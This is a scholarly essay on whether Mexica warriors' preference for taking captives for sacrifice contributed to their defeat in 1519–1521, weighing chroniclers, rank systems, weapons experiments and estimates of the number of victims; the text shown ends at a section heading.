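# Capture and Killing in the Spanish–Mexica War: Did Norms of Warfare Decide the Conquest, and Does the Case Bear on AI?

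## The Spanish–Mexica War and the argument from capture

The Spanish–Mexica War of 1519 to 1521 ended the power of the Mexica, who ruled the largest empire in Mesoamerica, a region that runs from central Mexico into Central America. Hernando Cortés led the Spanish side, which at first had a few hundred men. With reinforcements and a much larger number of Indigenous allies, they besieged the Mexica capital, Tenochtitlan, and took it in August 1521. Historians usually explain the result by some combination of allies, smallpox, steel, horses and leadership. An old explanation, called the capture argument here, adds that the Mexica lost partly because their customs of war led them to try to take enemies alive for sacrifice to their gods, while the Spaniards fought to kill.

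### The Mexica, their empire and Tlaxcala

The term "Aztec" is imprecise. Clendinnen's *Aztecs* (1991) uses it for the empire and calls the people of Tenochtitlan and its twin city, Tlatelolco, the Mexica, their own name for themselves. Their island city stood in a lake in the Valley of Mexico, where Mexico City is now. Like most people of central Mexico, they spoke Nahuatl, and historians call its speakers Nahuas.

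The Mexica came late to the valley and spent about a century under the Tepaneca Empire. Between 1428 and 1430 they and the people of Texcoco overthrew it (Isaac 1983, *Aztec Warfare*), then invited a third city, Tlacopan, to join as a junior partner. The term "Aztec Empire" refers to this Triple Alliance and the cities that paid it tribute. From 1440, under Moctezuma I, its armies pushed east towards the Gulf coast and south into Guerrero and Oaxaca, and Tenochtitlan came to dominate its partners. By the time the Spaniards arrived, the empire covered some 200,000 square kilometres and held perhaps five or six million people.

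The Aztec Empire depended on tribute, regular payments in goods or labour from cities that had lost to the alliance or submitted to it. *A Reevaluation of the Role of War Captives in the Aztec Empire* (Martin, 2022) counts 38 provinces. Twenty-one of them sent maize, beans, amaranth and chia to Tenochtitlan, enough to feed 200,000 people. All but two sent cloth, and some sent gold, feathers, cacao or rubber. The Mexica rarely installed governors or garrisons. They left local lords in place, married into their families, gave them presents, and expected them to supply imperial armies and send warriors. This kept costs down, but it also left subject cities with their own rulers and fighting men. When the war turned against Tenochtitlan, many of these cities stopped paying tribute or changed sides.

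Tlaxcala, a Nahua state in the mountains to the east, had never submitted to the Mexica and had grievances against them before Cortés arrived. Martin gives several reasons for the enmity. Tlaxcala lay close to the trade routes to the Gulf coast, and its people competed with the Mexica for cotton, feathers and rubber. It also had good farmland within easy reach of the valley. The Mexica accused the Tlaxcalans of stirring up revolts in the provinces and giving rebels military aid. Tlaxcala had once formed a bloc with two neighbouring states, Huexotzinco and Cholula, but long fighting wore Huexotzinco down and Cholula went over to the Mexica. The Mexica and Tlaxcalans also fought flower wars, prearranged battles between Nahua states whose purpose historians dispute. In 1487, when the Mexica rededicated their Great Temple, they sacrificed many prisoners from Tlaxcala and its neighbours, according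 to the chronicles that Isaac follows.

### The course of the war

The name of the war is disputed. "Conquest" long implied praise, and "invasion" fits some phases better than others. The historian Matthew Restall has promoted "Spanish-Aztec War". Vitus Huber, in the introduction to Huber and Schwaller's *Beyond Cortés and Montezuma* (2025), objects that such a name leaves out the Tlaxcalans and the other Indigenous peoples who fought beside the Spaniards, and that "war" hides the three centuries of colonial presence that followed. Huber prefers the Spanish *Conquista*. This report's term, "Spanish–Mexica War", has the same fault, since most of the people who fought on Cortés's side were not Spanish.

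The main events run as follows.

- April 1519: Cortés lands on the Gulf coast, near what becomes Veracruz. The earliest Spanish document from Mexico, a petition, bears the signatures of 346 members of the expedition, which gives some idea of its size.
- September 1519: The Tlaxcalans fight the Spaniards in several battles, then make an alliance with them that lasts through the war.
- 8 November 1519: Cortés meets the ruler of Tenochtitlan, the second Moctezuma (also spelled Motecuhzoma or Montezuma). The Mexica let the Spaniards into the city, and the Spaniards seize Moctezuma as a hostage. The two sides then live alongside each other for about seven months, a period that Molina Villeta (2024) examines in *Rendición, convivencia y muerte en Tenochtitlán*.
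- May 1520: Cortés leaves for the coast to deal with a rival Spanish force. In his absence the Spaniards in the city slaughter unarmed Mexica warriors who are dancing at the festival of Toxcatl. The Mexica rise against them.
- End of June 1520: Moctezuma dies in the fighting, in circumstances on which the accounts conflict. The Mexica drive the Spaniards out with terrible losses.
- Summer 1520 to May 1521: Cortés and his allies campaign around the valley to weaken the empire before they attack the capital, the phase that Espino López (2021) treats in *Canibalismo, masacres y esclavismo en las campañas cortesianas*.
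- Autumn 1520: Smallpox, a disease new to Mexico, reaches Tenochtitlan and rages for about sixty days. Some of those who survive the disease starve because nobody is well enough to feed them. It kills Moctezuma's successor, Cuitláhuac, and Cuauhtémoc takes the throne.
- May to 13 August 1521: The Spaniards and their allies besiege the city from the causeways and, with small sailing ships called brigantines, from the lake. They level much of it as they advance. The siege ends when a brigantine captain, Garci Holguín, catches Cuauhtémoc in a canoe, a scene that Cortés describes in a letter excerpted by Fitch (2004) in *Cuauhtemoc Is Taken Prisoner*.

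### The chroniclers and their interests

Arguments about Mexica warfare lean on a handful of texts, and all of their writers wanted something.

Cortés had defied the governor of Cuba to march inland, so he badly needed King Charles's approval, and success was the best way to get it. Clendinnen finds a "high degree of invention" in his letters to the king, along with steady exaggeration of his control over his men and allies. The best-known example is his claim that Moctezuma voluntarily handed over his realm to Charles. There is good reason to doubt this story, because it would make later Mexica resistance treason and the Spanish war just.

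Bernal Díaz del Castillo fought under Cortés and decades later wrote his *True History*, which was published in 1632, after his death. His account is valuable because he had faced Mexica warriors and could describe how they charged, but he shared the Spanish habit of exaggerating human sacrifice. Martin singles out his claim that Moctezuma continued daily killings even as a prisoner of the Spaniards. Other Spanish authors were not eyewitnesses. Francisco López de Gómara, Cortés's chaplain and secretary, published a history in 1552 without ever having been to the New World, as Camilla Townsend (2003) points out in *Burying the White Gods*.

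The Franciscan friar Bernardino de Sahagún worked with Nahua informants and assistants to compile the Florentine Codex, a twelve-book account of Nahua life in Nahuatl and Spanish. Its last book recounts the war. The codex is the richest source on Mexica customs, but it has two weaknesses that affect what it says about captives. Sahagún was trying to replace the religion he was recording, and his Spanish text sometimes adds things that are not in the Nahuatl, such as remarks on cannibalism. His informants were also young men when the empire fell, and Martin suspects that they did not know exactly how senior warriors had earned their rank.

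Diego Durán, a Dominican friar, and Hernando Alvarado Tezozomoc, a grandson of Moctezuma, both wrote histories of Tenochtitlan's kings later in the sixteenth century. Their accounts are so similar that scholars infer a common source, a lost chronicle they call Crónica X. When both describe the same massacre, they are therefore closer to one witness than to two. The anonymous Codex Ramírez, which historians of Aztec war also often quote, probably belongs to the same group of related texts. Durán and Tezozomoc write from Tenochtitlan's side. Isaac notes that neither gives Texcoco any role in the victory over the Tepanecs, while Ixtlilxochitl, the main historian from Texcoco, stresses its role. They also sometimes disagree on numbers. For one battle against the people of Chalco, Durán reports 500 captives and Tezozomoc reports 200.

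All surviving Indigenous texts on the war were written after it, most of them decades later under Spanish rule. According to Brumfiel's *Aztec Religion and Warfare*, a review of several books, scholars once sorted such documents by reliability but now try to identify how the informant, the friar who asked the questions, the copyist and the publisher each shaped the text. These influences can bias the evidence about capture in opposite directions. A Spaniard who wanted to justify the war had reason to exaggerate the number of sacrificial victims, which would make capture look like the purpose of Mexica fighting. A history that celebrates Tenochtitlan's kings may well exaggerate how many enemies they killed in battle.

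### From Prescott's remark to an explanation of defeat

The observation that Aztec warriors preferred to take captives is older than the argument that this contributed to their defeat. Prescott (1843), in *History of the Conquest of Mexico*, wrote that they "did not seek to kill their enemies, so much as to take them prisoners". He added that they measured a man's valour by the number of his prisoners and would accept no ransom for them. The remark comes in an opening survey of Aztec institutions, between passages on tactics and military discipline, and Prescott does not connect it with the defeat there. Martin reads him as thinking the custom harmed the Mexica war effort. That may be right, though the chapter treats it as one custom among many.

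George Vaillant made the point much more strongly in *Aztecs of Mexico* (1941). He called taking captives "the great aim" of warfare and described battles as short and hand-to-hand, with few losses on either side except prisoners. The passages that Isaac quotes concern wars among Mesoamerican states, but a later writer could easily conclude from their picture of low-casualty war that the Mexica were unready for anything deadlier.

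Jacques Soustelle contrasted Aztec warfare with Europe's in *Daily Life of the Aztecs on the Eve of the Spanish Conquest*, published in English in 1961. He held that the Aztecs went to war to show the will of their god Huitzilopochtli and had no wish to ruin a country or massacre its people. He thought they would have found modern war, with its systematic extermination, incomprehensible and atrocious. Martin cites Soustelle for the view that Spanish pragmatism beat a ritualized and inflexible way of fighting. On this view, capture is an important part of the explanation because it reflects a clash between two ideas of war. Two Mexican anthropologists, Canseco in 1966 and Monjarás-Ruiz in 1976, also held that the Aztecs put taking prisoners ahead of destroying the enemy, so by the 1970s this was close to the standard account.

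The archaeologist Alfonso Caso had a related idea. In Brumfiel's summary, he thought religion drove the Aztecs to expand and then fatally limited them, because ritual took the place of technical invention. On that view, the Mexica fell to a more progressive culture, and how they fought does little to explain their defeat.

Conrad and Demarest's *Religion and Empire* (1984) gives the most weight to captives, but it focuses on how the need for them affected the state. They built on Miguel León-Portilla's argument that a high official named Tlacaelel reformed Mexica ideology in the fifteenth century and gave warriors a sacred duty to take prisoners for sacrifice. According to Conrad and Demarest, this mission drove the empire's expansion but also left it politically unstable and militarily inflexible, which contributed to its defeat. Their argument doesn't depend on Spaniards escaping from Mexica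 warriors who tried to capture them, because the demand for victims had already weakened the empire.

The battlefield version took its best-known form in the following decade. Clendinnen called the Mexica refusal to give up live capture "possibly decisive" in the siege. Hugh Thomas, in *Conquest* (1993), partly blamed the defeat on the same preference, as Tzvetan Todorov had done in 1982. Thomas and others had in mind the mechanism Martin describes, in which Spaniards survived encounters that should have been fatal, and fought again, because the Mexica were unwilling to kill in battle. Thomas also believed that Mexica weapons were made to wound. None of these authors thought the preference for capture alone explained the defeat. Thomas treats it as one factor in a long narrative, while Clendinnen gives it more weight but qualifies her claim with "possibly". Even Restall, a longtime critic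 of myths about the conquest, wrote in 2003 that the practice hampered the Mexica.

Isaac had already argued in 1983 that the standard picture conflicted with the chronicles, which are full of battlefield slaughter. Ross Hassig's *Aztec Warfare* (1988) studied the strategy and logistics behind Mexica campaigns. Martin goes furthest, concluding that historians should stop treating captives as a factor in the war at all.

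### The argument in five premises

Defenders of the capture argument mostly give it in a sentence or two while telling a story about something else. Stated in full, the argument requires five premises.

1. Mexica warriors preferred captives to kills. Given the choice, a warrior would rather bring a man back alive than leave him dead on the field, whether for the sake of rank, religion or both. It is not enough that the Mexica took prisoners, since nearly every army does. The preference has to be strong enough to change how they fought.
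2. They kept to this preference against the Spaniards. A custom that held between Nahua neighbours might not survive contact with strangers who had cannon and horses, and the Mexica had about two years in which to change their minds.
3. The Spaniards had no matching restraint. The argument is about a difference between the two sides. If Spaniards also had strong reasons to take people alive, or rules about whom they could kill, the difference shrinks.
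4. The difference affected the outcome. Enough Spaniards must have escaped death because someone was trying to drag them away, and their survival must have mattered enough, in a war with far more Indigenous fighters than Spanish ones, to alter who won. A weaker version claims only that it altered how long the war took or what it cost.
5. The difference was one of culture, and not of tools or intellect. It has to come from learned customs and aims. If Mexica warriors grappled with armoured men because obsidian blades did not reliably kill them, the explanation is steel. If they failed to see what kind of war they were in, it is a failure of reasoning, which is a separate claim and a much more insulting one.

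Writers who sound alike rely on different parts of this list. In his sentence, Prescott claims only that Mexica warriors preferred captives. Thomas and Clendinnen also need that preference to have persisted against the Spaniards and affected the fighting. Conrad and Demarest could drop the claim about combat with Spaniards and still hold that the demand for victims weakened the empire. Critics can likewise dispute different parts. Martin rejects the argument's starting premise, that warriors fought to take captives, but a historian could accept Prescott's claim and still think the Mexica would have lost anyway.

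## How and why Mexica warriors took captives

The capture argument starts with the individual warrior, whose aims could differ from the empire's. The empire's reasons for a campaign, such as tribute, do not settle whether he tried to capture or kill an enemy at close range. The strongest evidence that he wanted a captive is the system of rewards described in both the Florentine Codex and the Codex Mendoza, a painted manuscript with Spanish notes from about 1541. Most of the evidence against this comes from weapons, formations and pictures of battle.

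### From birth to the first captive

Every Mexica man except the enslaved trained for war. Dodds Pennock (2022), in *A warlike culture?*, describes how this preparation began at birth. Adults put miniature weapons in a newborn boy's hands, and experienced warriors buried his umbilical cord on a battlefield. When he was twenty days old, his parents promised him to one of the temple schools. A few boys, mostly nobles, went to the *calmecac*, which trained priests. The rest went to the *telpochcalli*, where they learned to fight under the protection of the god Tezcatlipoca. Even landless labourers who paid no tax had to serve.

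Capture also shaped how people at home thought about war. They saw a woman in labour as fighting to capture a baby, and greeted her afterwards as a warrior back from battle. While her husband was on campaign, a wife rose at midnight and carried the leg bones of his earlier captives to the temple, where she begged the gods to spare him. According to household omens, if a man kicked the hearthstones, his feet would be deadened in war and he would fall into enemy hands, and if he ate a tamale that had stuck to the pot, his arrow would miss. Families evidently expected their men to shoot people as well as seize them.

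According to Book 8 of the Florentine Codex, a boy began growing a lock of hair at the back of his head at about ten and kept it until he had helped to take a captive. A youth who still wore it after several campaigns faced taunts. Martin adds that first-time warriors could join a battle only once the enemy had begun to run, when taking a captive was easiest.

At this stage, helping with a capture was enough, and up to six youths could share one. Under the rules in the codex, the chief captor got the trunk and right thigh of the sacrificed prisoner, the next man got the left thigh, and the others each got part of an arm. A young man who took a captive unaided earned much more. He went before the ruler, whose stewards painted his face red and his temples yellow and gave him a decorated cloak.

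### Ranks, dress and the value of a captive

More captives brought higher standing. The Codex Mendoza has a series of paintings of warriors, each gripping a prisoner by the hair, whose dress becomes grander as the number of captives rises:

- One captive: a cloak with a flower pattern.
- Two captives: a war suit with a tall conical cap, in the style of the Huastecs, a people of the Gulf coast.
- Three captives: a butterfly-shaped device that the warrior wore on his back.
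- Four captives: a jaguar suit.

The painters placed members of two elite orders above these men, and the commanders above both. The Florentine Codex also treats the fourth captive as a threshold. Once a man had taken four, the ruler had the man's hair cut in the style of a seasoned warrior, a *tequihua*, and the man could sit with the other veterans in their hall. Dodds Pennock points out that priests who fought had their own parallel ranks and also rose according to the number of captives they took.

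Where a captive came from also mattered. According to Sahagún's informants, capturing ten Huastecs brought a man no renown, while captives from Huexotzinco or nearby Atlixco, whose warriors the Mexica respected, brought him a great deal. Cervera Obregón (2016), in *Mexica War*, notes that commoners had few ways to advance other than taking captives, but that nobles kept the most important ranks for themselves. He also accepts that captives counted for more than kills, which he calls "a rather contradictory situation where warfare is concerned". His acceptance of this carries weight because he is an archaeologist of weapons who thinks scholars have paid too much attention to ritual and too little to fighting.

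Everyone in the city could read these distinctions. Clendinnen describes a public dance at which a great warrior wears his "military biography" in his insignia and the people around him leave a respectful space. She suggests that men may have felt most fully like warriors during such displays, and that combat was only one part of the experience. A dancer's costume, however, is evidence of what the Mexica admired and only indirect evidence of how they fought.

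Clendinnen's earlier article, "The Cost of Courage in Aztec Society" (1985), describes the competitive and insecure life of warriors under this system, in which a man's standing depended on single encounters that he might well lose. A youth who kept failing went back to ordinary labour, and even a successful warrior could be captured. Captor and captive addressed each other as father and son, and the captor did not eat his captive's flesh, since he might one day die the same way. On her account, a capture had to be a man's own deed because it was a contest between two men for honour. Mexica law seems to have protected this idea, since Spanish lists of native laws record the death penalty for a warrior who claimed another man's captive or gave his own away.

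In *Alimento para el sol y la tierra*, a doctoral thesis on Mexica captives, Salazar Delgado (2022) shows that Nahuatl speakers distinguished a war captive (*malli*) from a slave (*tlacotli*). Spanish chroniclers confused the two, and several modern historians followed them. Slaves could also be sacrificed, but a warrior earned no promotion for a slave bought at the market. Salazar Delgado adds that the Mexica justified capture by the need to feed the Sun and the Earth, but also had more worldly motives.

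### How to take a man alive

It is much harder to say how a warrior took a captive. Hassig (2016), in *Combat and Capture in the Aztec Empire*, explains part of the difficulty. The chroniclers recorded battles and their outcomes but paid little attention to individual combat, and historians filled the gap by analogy with medieval Europe, where soldiers also had swords, shields, bows and armour. But men with similar weapons don't necessarily use them in the same way or for the same purpose. Hassig therefore starts from what a fighter wanted to achieve and works out how he could have done it with the weapons he had.

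The best time to take captives was probably during the pursuit, when the enemy's formation had broken and many of his men were tired, wounded or alone. In Hassig's *Mexico and the Spanish Conquest* (1994), a battle opens with a barrage of missiles, under which men advance with broadswords and thrusting spears. Nobody could take a prisoner during the barrage. When the lines met, warriors fought in shifts, and Díaz del Castillo saw whole units rotate on and off the field. Officers gave orders by conch shell and by small drums carried on their backs, while flags kept men with their own district or town. If one side broke, a war drum signalled the pursuit.

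Clendinnen describes the fighting as more formal. In her 1985 article she wrote of a "formal rhetoric of gesture", which Dodds Pennock takes to mean that fighters adopted set stances to show they were ready, much as fencers do. Painters represented capture by a hand on the prisoner's warrior lock, and Dodds Pennock suggests that seizing the lock may have been the formal sign that a duel was over. If so, a beaten man would have stopped fighting because both sides understood the gesture, and his captor wouldn't have had to overpower him completely.

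A convention of giving in once seized by the hair would solve a practical problem, since it is very hard to drag off an armed man who is still struggling. But Dodds Pennock applies the idea to flower wars, where both sides had agreed to meet and shared the same conventions, and she offers it only as a possibility. There is less reason to expect warriors to give in this way when a Mexica army stormed a rebel town. Durán also wrote that warriors "often preferred to be torn to pieces rather than be captured", which seems inconsistent with such a convention.

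In *The Aztec Empire* (1987), Nigel Davies found no solid evidence of how one man was supposed to capture another in battle, and concluded that groups of warriors probably did it together. Martin cites this as a reason to doubt that individual warriors aimed to take captives, but it seems better read as evidence that they did. The Florentine Codex has rules for sharing credit among as many as six captors, which would be unnecessary unless men often worked together. It reserves the greater honour for a man who acted alone, which suggests that solo captures were harder and rarer.

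### Were the weapons made to wound?

Clendinnen shared Thomas's belief that Mexica weapons were made to wound. If they were right, the preference for captives shaped the army's weapons as well as how it fought. Most of the debate concerns the *macuahuitl*, a flat wooden sword or club with obsidian blades set in grooves along its edges. González Rizo (2024) dates this fairly recent weapon to between 1100 and 1521.

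Spanish soldiers feared the weapon. Several wrote that it could kill a horse with one blow, and people said the two-handed version, about six feet long, could cut a man in half. Martin relies on these accounts and on Hassig's finding that the weapon grew larger over time, which Martin takes as a sign that its makers wanted it to be deadlier.

Cervera Obregón tested the stories by using a replica macuahuitl on a pig carcass, in an experiment he published in 2006. It cut flesh very effectively but could not cut through bone. A cut to the bone can kill by blood loss or later infection, so the result counts against the idea that the macuahuitl was harmless by design. It also means that the tales of severed horses' heads and bisected men are probably exaggerated. Martin reports both findings but gives more weight to the first.

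The blades also broke easily. *Aclaraciones historiográficas sobre el artículo* (Cervera Obregón, 2009), a letter to the Mexican journal *Arqueología*, recalls an earlier trial by Francisco González Rul, who had made replicas for a museum in Mexico City. González Rul rated the weapon highly effective, but found that its blades withstood only one moderately hard blow against something like a cane shield. A warrior who struck a shield early in a fight might be left with little more than a wooden club.

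Cervera Obregón wrote the letter in response to another archaeologist, who had tested two light pine replicas on a dead sheep. He complained that the other man had ignored Cervera Obregón's experiments, and he rejected the conclusion that Mesoamerican weapons were designed to wound and not to kill, but left his reasons for another occasion. The sheep trial is still informative, because it showed that the damage depended on the stroke. Straight blows to the ribs and throat made cuts that were mostly a few millimetres deep and knocked out nearly all the blades. A circular, slicing stroke to the back of the neck cut two centimetres deep, into the tops of the vertebrae, without losing the blades. All three strokes left splinters of obsidian in the wound. The same weapon could therefore disable or kill, and a trained warrior had some choice between the two.

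Mexica warriors could wound a man without killing him. At the festival of Tlacaxipehualiztli, they tied a captive to a round stone and gave him weakened weapons. Elite warriors then fought him in turn, trying to cut him lightly so that he bled but did not die outright. Nobody could take this much care in battle, but armour would have had a similar effect there. Quilted cotton and a shield protected a man's trunk, which made his arms and legs the natural targets. A deep cut in the thigh put a man out of the fight and made him easy to lead away.

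Missiles are better evidence of an intention to kill. Hassig's *War and Society in Ancient Mesoamerica* (1992) reports that the *atlatl*, a wooden spear-thrower about 60 centimetres long, gave a spear almost 60 per cent more thrust than throwing it by hand, and had a range of up to 60 metres. Obsidian arrowheads easily pierced bare flesh, and slingstones could hurt even a man in metal armour. A warrior shooting into a crowd could not choose to spare a man for sacrifice. Martin makes this point especially about the atlatl, because it was a weapon of the elite, who are supposed to have cared most about taking captives.

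Martin is right that an army with this equipment expected to kill. It is less clear how strongly this counts as evidence against a preference for captives, because the missiles came first and weakened the enemy before men with swords, spears and clubs attacked. He also writes that Mexica weapons were not suited to disabling people, but he overlooks the *quauhololli*, a blunt mace that Cervera Obregón lists among the standard weapons for close combat. Martin believes that no macuahuitl survives, but Cervera Obregón mentions one that archaeologists recently dug up in Mexico City, which may provide better evidence about the weapon.

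### Dodds Pennock and Martin on what warriors wanted

Two articles published in October 2022 reach almost opposite conclusions about Mexica captive-taking. In one, Dodds Pennock argues that capturing rather than killing was "the prevailing approach to warfare in all contexts", though less common in sieges and pitched battles than in small fights. The ideal was single combat, in which a warrior weakened his opponent until he could take him. She grants that this method has little to recommend it for winning campaigns, and thinks it makes sense only if the sacred side of war mattered more than the practical side.

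Her explanation starts with Mexica accounts of creation, in which the gods gave their blood, and some their bodies, to make people and set the sun in motion. Humans owed blood in return, and captives supplied some of it. The state also had its own reasons to encourage this belief. In 1431, soon after the Mexica won their independence, their ruler Itzcoatl destroyed the old painted histories and had new ones made, which put war at the centre of Mexica identity. Hassig had concluded that religion was largely a justification for wars that rulers wanted anyway. Dodds Pennock agrees that rulers used religion, but argues that they and their subjects also believed it, and that ignoring the reasons people gave for their actions is patronising.

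Martin concludes that Mexica warriors took prisoners when they had the chance but did not fight in order to get them. If they had preferred capture, he reasons, warriors would have spread out to find opponents, and generals would have favoured raids and night attacks, which yield prisoners. The accounts he collects describe massed, orderly formations instead. Díaz del Castillo saw men "charging with closed ranks", and an anonymous conquistador wrote that Mexica squadrons moved in perfect order. Their generals tried to break the enemy line with a massed charge or get round its flank, and made heavy use of ambushes, feints and scouts. Seizing anyone was physically difficult when men fought so close together.

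Martin also looks at pictures. Book 12 of the Florentine Codex has many scenes of street fighting in Tenochtitlan, but captives appear in only one group of four panels. They are also rare in the Lienzo de Tlaxcala, a painted history of the war from the Tlaxcalan side, and in the Lienzo de Quauhquechollan, where Nahua allies of the Spaniards recorded their part in the invasion of Guatemala. Dead and dismembered bodies are common in all three works. Martin thinks it unlikely that the painters left captives out to avoid the subject of sacrifice, since they kept depicting the old rituals elsewhere.

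This sample is skewed because every work in it shows a war that Spaniards took part in. Two of the works come from peoples who fought on the Spanish side and wanted credit for it, and they had little reason to emphasize the taking of prisoners for sacrifice. Mexica art from before the invasion looks different. The Stone of Tizoc, a monument of the 1480s, has a row of figures around its side who grasp captives by the hair. Each captive represents a defeated town rather than a man caught in a particular fight, so Martin could fairly answer that the gesture was a symbol, but the Mexica still chose a man taking a prisoner as their image of victory.

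Martin has a better argument in the story of Tlacahuepan, a brother of Moctezuma who commanded an army against Huexotzinco. Durán writes that Tlacahuepan was surrounded and killed fifty men before the enemy overcame him, and that the Mexica admired him for it. So they honoured killing, at least in some circumstances. But a surrounded man cannot lead a prisoner off the field, so his story is poor evidence of what warriors did when they could choose between killing and capturing.

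Dodds Pennock's case also has weak points. She supports her statement about "all contexts" by citing Las Casas and José de Acosta, churchmen who wrote decades after the conquest and had never faced a Mexica army. Her account of structured duels is also hard to reconcile with the closed ranks that Díaz del Castillo describes from experience. The duels could have taken place at the edges of a battle or after a line had broken, but then they would not have been the main way of fighting.

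Her claim that capture makes sense only on sacred terms confuses the warrior's motives with the state's. A young commoner who wanted a cloak, a more prestigious hairstyle and his neighbours' respect had reason enough to take a man alive, whatever his religious beliefs. Religion is needed mainly to explain why the state rewarded warriors for living captives instead of heads. Even there it may not be the whole explanation, since public sacrifice also frightened the enemy, and a live prisoner is harder to fake than a report of a kill.

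Much of the disagreement disappears once commanders' aims are separated from individual warriors' incentives. Massed charges show how commanders tried to win, and the rewards show what a man could gain for himself. An army may need its soldiers to hold formation while each of them hopes for a chance to break away and take a prisoner. Loot has long caused officers in other armies much the same trouble. Martin accepts that captives brought Mexica warriors promotion and other rewards, but he denies that taking captives was a major goal. His case for that depends heavily on whether the promotion texts can be trusted.

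### Can the promotion texts be trusted?

Martin has several doubts about the Codex Mendoza and the Florentine Codex. Neither fully explains how promotion worked. The warriors in the Codex Mendoza aren't fighting in any known battle, and their prisoners may be symbols, much as a burning temple stood for a conquered town. The painters included generals but did not show how they had earned their posts. Martin thinks the low value of Huastec captives in the Florentine Codex reflects Mexica contempt for Huastecs, not a real rule. He also thinks it unlikely that Moctezuma personally rewarded everyone after a campaign with tens of thousands of men, and suspects that the ceremony is idealized or imaginary.

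The point about generals is fair, and it fits with the nobles' hold on the top ranks. The objection about Huastecs is weaker, because systems of honour often reflect contempt, and the Mexica could have given little credit for captives from a people they despised. The ceremony is also less absurd than Martin makes it sound. Cervera Obregón estimates that Tenochtitlan itself could field about 20,000 men, and the ruler would have had to receive only those who had taken a captive, perhaps only those who had done so alone. Even if the informants embellished the scene, they could still have remembered correctly what the rewards were for.

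The agreement between the two manuscripts also gives some support to the principle that warriors were rewarded for taking captives. The manuscripts come from different projects, about thirty years apart, and one consists mainly of pictures while the other is a long Nahuatl text. The Spanish judge Alonso de Zorita, whom Dodds Pennock cites alongside them, also connected rewards with captives. This agreement would largely hold even if the manuscripts gave the wrong number of captives for some costumes.

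Martin's argument that taking captives was not the only way to advance is better supported. Durán wrote that the warrior societies also accepted "brave deeds". Scouts and spies won material rewards. Motolinía, an early Franciscan missionary, praised the Tlaxcalans as valiant both "in killing the enemy and in taking prisoners". If men could also advance by killing or spying, a warrior who saw no chance of a capture had good reason to try to kill, and the preference for captives was a strong incentive rather than a rule.

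He suggests that capture was mainly a task for novices. Sahagún's young informants, he argues, may have assumed that senior men shared their goal. This would explain how a real custom came to look like the purpose of the whole army.

Martin's idea doesn't fit the ladder of ranks very well, however. A novice needed one captive, and could share him with five friends. The jaguar suit required four. Warriors who had reached that level were no longer beginners, yet they could earn further honours by taking more captives from respected enemies. The problem of young informants also affects the Codex Mendoza less, because it dates from only about twenty years after the war, when men who had been veterans in 1519 could still be alive. Martin's idea does explain why the pressure to take captives may have been uneven. It would have been strongest on youths who still wore the lock of hair at the back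 of the head, and weaker on veterans in the front ranks, who had already earned their reputations and had an enemy line to break.

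## How many captives the Mexica state needed and how many enemies it killed

Rulers and priests had their own reason to want captives, because they needed people to sacrifice in the temples. Much of Martin's case depends on how many they needed. If priests killed tens of thousands of people a year, Mexica generals would have had to plan campaigns around taking captives, whereas ordinary battles would have supplied a few hundred without special effort. But nobody who could have counted the victims left a reliable figure.

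### The chroniclers' totals

The best-known figure is for the rededication of the Great Temple, or Templo Mayor, in 1487. Durán wrote that priests killed 80,400 men there in four days, and the Annals of Cuauhtitlan, another text of the 1570s, gives the same number. *Mass Murder or Religious Homicide?* (Dodds Pennock, 2012) compares it with other figures. The painter of the Codex Telleriano-Remensis recorded 20,000, although whoever added the Spanish notes misread the number signs as 4,000. Juan de Torquemada, a friar writing in the early seventeenth century, gave both 72,344 and 60,000.

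Dodds Pennock doubts that four sacrificers could have killed 80,000 people in the time. Working day and night, each would have had about 17 seconds per victim. The demographer Sherburne Cook allowed two minutes per victim and estimated a maximum of about 14,100. Martin asks how the Mexica would have fed and housed so many prisoners, and what they did with the bodies. Still, something unusual probably happened in 1487. One chronicler wrote that the people of the city found the smell of blood unbearable.

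The other famous number is Andrés de Tapia's count of 136,000 skulls on the great *tzompantli* of Tenochtitlan, a rack on which the Mexica displayed the skulls of sacrificial victims. Tapia, one of Cortés's soldiers, described sixty or seventy tall beams in a row, with poles fixed across the gaps between them and five skulls on each pole. He and a companion counted the poles and multiplied by five.

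Tapia's total doesn't fit his description of the rack. The total implies 27,200 poles, so a single row of seventy beams would have needed nearly 400 poles in every gap, one above the other. Even if each layer of skulls were only 15 centimetres high, the rack would have been about 60 metres high. Bernard Ortiz de Montellano concluded from the size of the temple precinct that the rack could have held at most 60,000 skulls. Cook, however, saw no reason to doubt Tapia, whom he considered a competent soldier. He divided Tapia's total by the 32 years since the rededication and got 4,250 victims a year.

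Early writers' estimates of how many people priests killed each year range from fifty to fifty thousand. Cortés told the king the number was three or four thousand. Others repeated a figure of 20,000, which may go back to a letter by the first bishop of Mexico, although Dodds Pennock could not find the original claim. Bartolomé de Las Casas, who campaigned against Spanish abuses in the Americas, believed the number had never passed fifty and called the larger figure "the testimony of brigands". These estimates seem to reflect each man's opinion of the conquest at least as much as any evidence. Some also cover all of central Mexico, while others cover only Tenochtitlan.

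### Counting from the ritual calendar

A more promising method is to add up the victims at each festival of the Mexica year. Martin does this with Durán's figures and gets between 250 and 300 a year for Tenochtitlan. About 60 people were killed at Tlacaxipehualiztli, the largest regular sacrifice, at most twelve at Toxcatl, and six at Ochpaniztli. Some festivals had no human victims. The New Fire ceremony, one of the most important, was held once every 52 years and required one death.

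Dodds Pennock found 87 occasions for sacrifice in a year in the Florentine Codex, or about one every four days. Most involved one to five people. She estimates about 500 victims for the regular calendar, with a range of 300 to 600.

Martin cites this range to support his own low figure, and notes that Dodds Pennock leaves room for a higher one. But the range is only the first step in her calculation, and her final estimate is higher. The range omits extraordinary ceremonies and counts each rite only once for the whole city. Some rites may have taken place separately in each district, and if all of them did, the total would be twenty times as large. She thinks multiplying the whole count by twenty would go too far, but that some multiplication is reasonable. For the years around the Spanish invasion, she concludes that the number was "in the low thousands", perhaps one per cent of a city of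 a quarter of a million. For the peak in the later fifteenth century, she suggests anything from 1,000 to 20,000.

The missing ceremonies could matter a great deal. Chávez Balderas (2024) points out in *The Offering of Life* that, if the written sources are accurate, most victims died on exceptional occasions, especially the inauguration of the Templo Mayor, but also coronations, rulers' funerals and droughts. That condition is important because the sources include the 80,400 figure. Still, an average can hide the kind of demand that would affect a war. A king might need several hundred prisoners by the date of his coronation, a demand that the yearly calendar of ceremonies would never have created.

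New rulers did fight inaugural wars that supplied victims for the celebrations. Martin replies that these campaigns often went against provinces that had rebelled after the previous king's death, and that Durán describes heavy killing in them and no special effort to take more prisoners. He also points out that in the Codex Mendoza's tribute lists, only one province, Tepeacac, had to send captives. Durán says that subject cities sent captives routinely, but Martin suspects that these were slaves. The tribute lists are fairly good evidence that the temples were not desperately short of victims, because the Mexica could have demanded prisoners from more provinces if they had been.

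### What archaeologists have found

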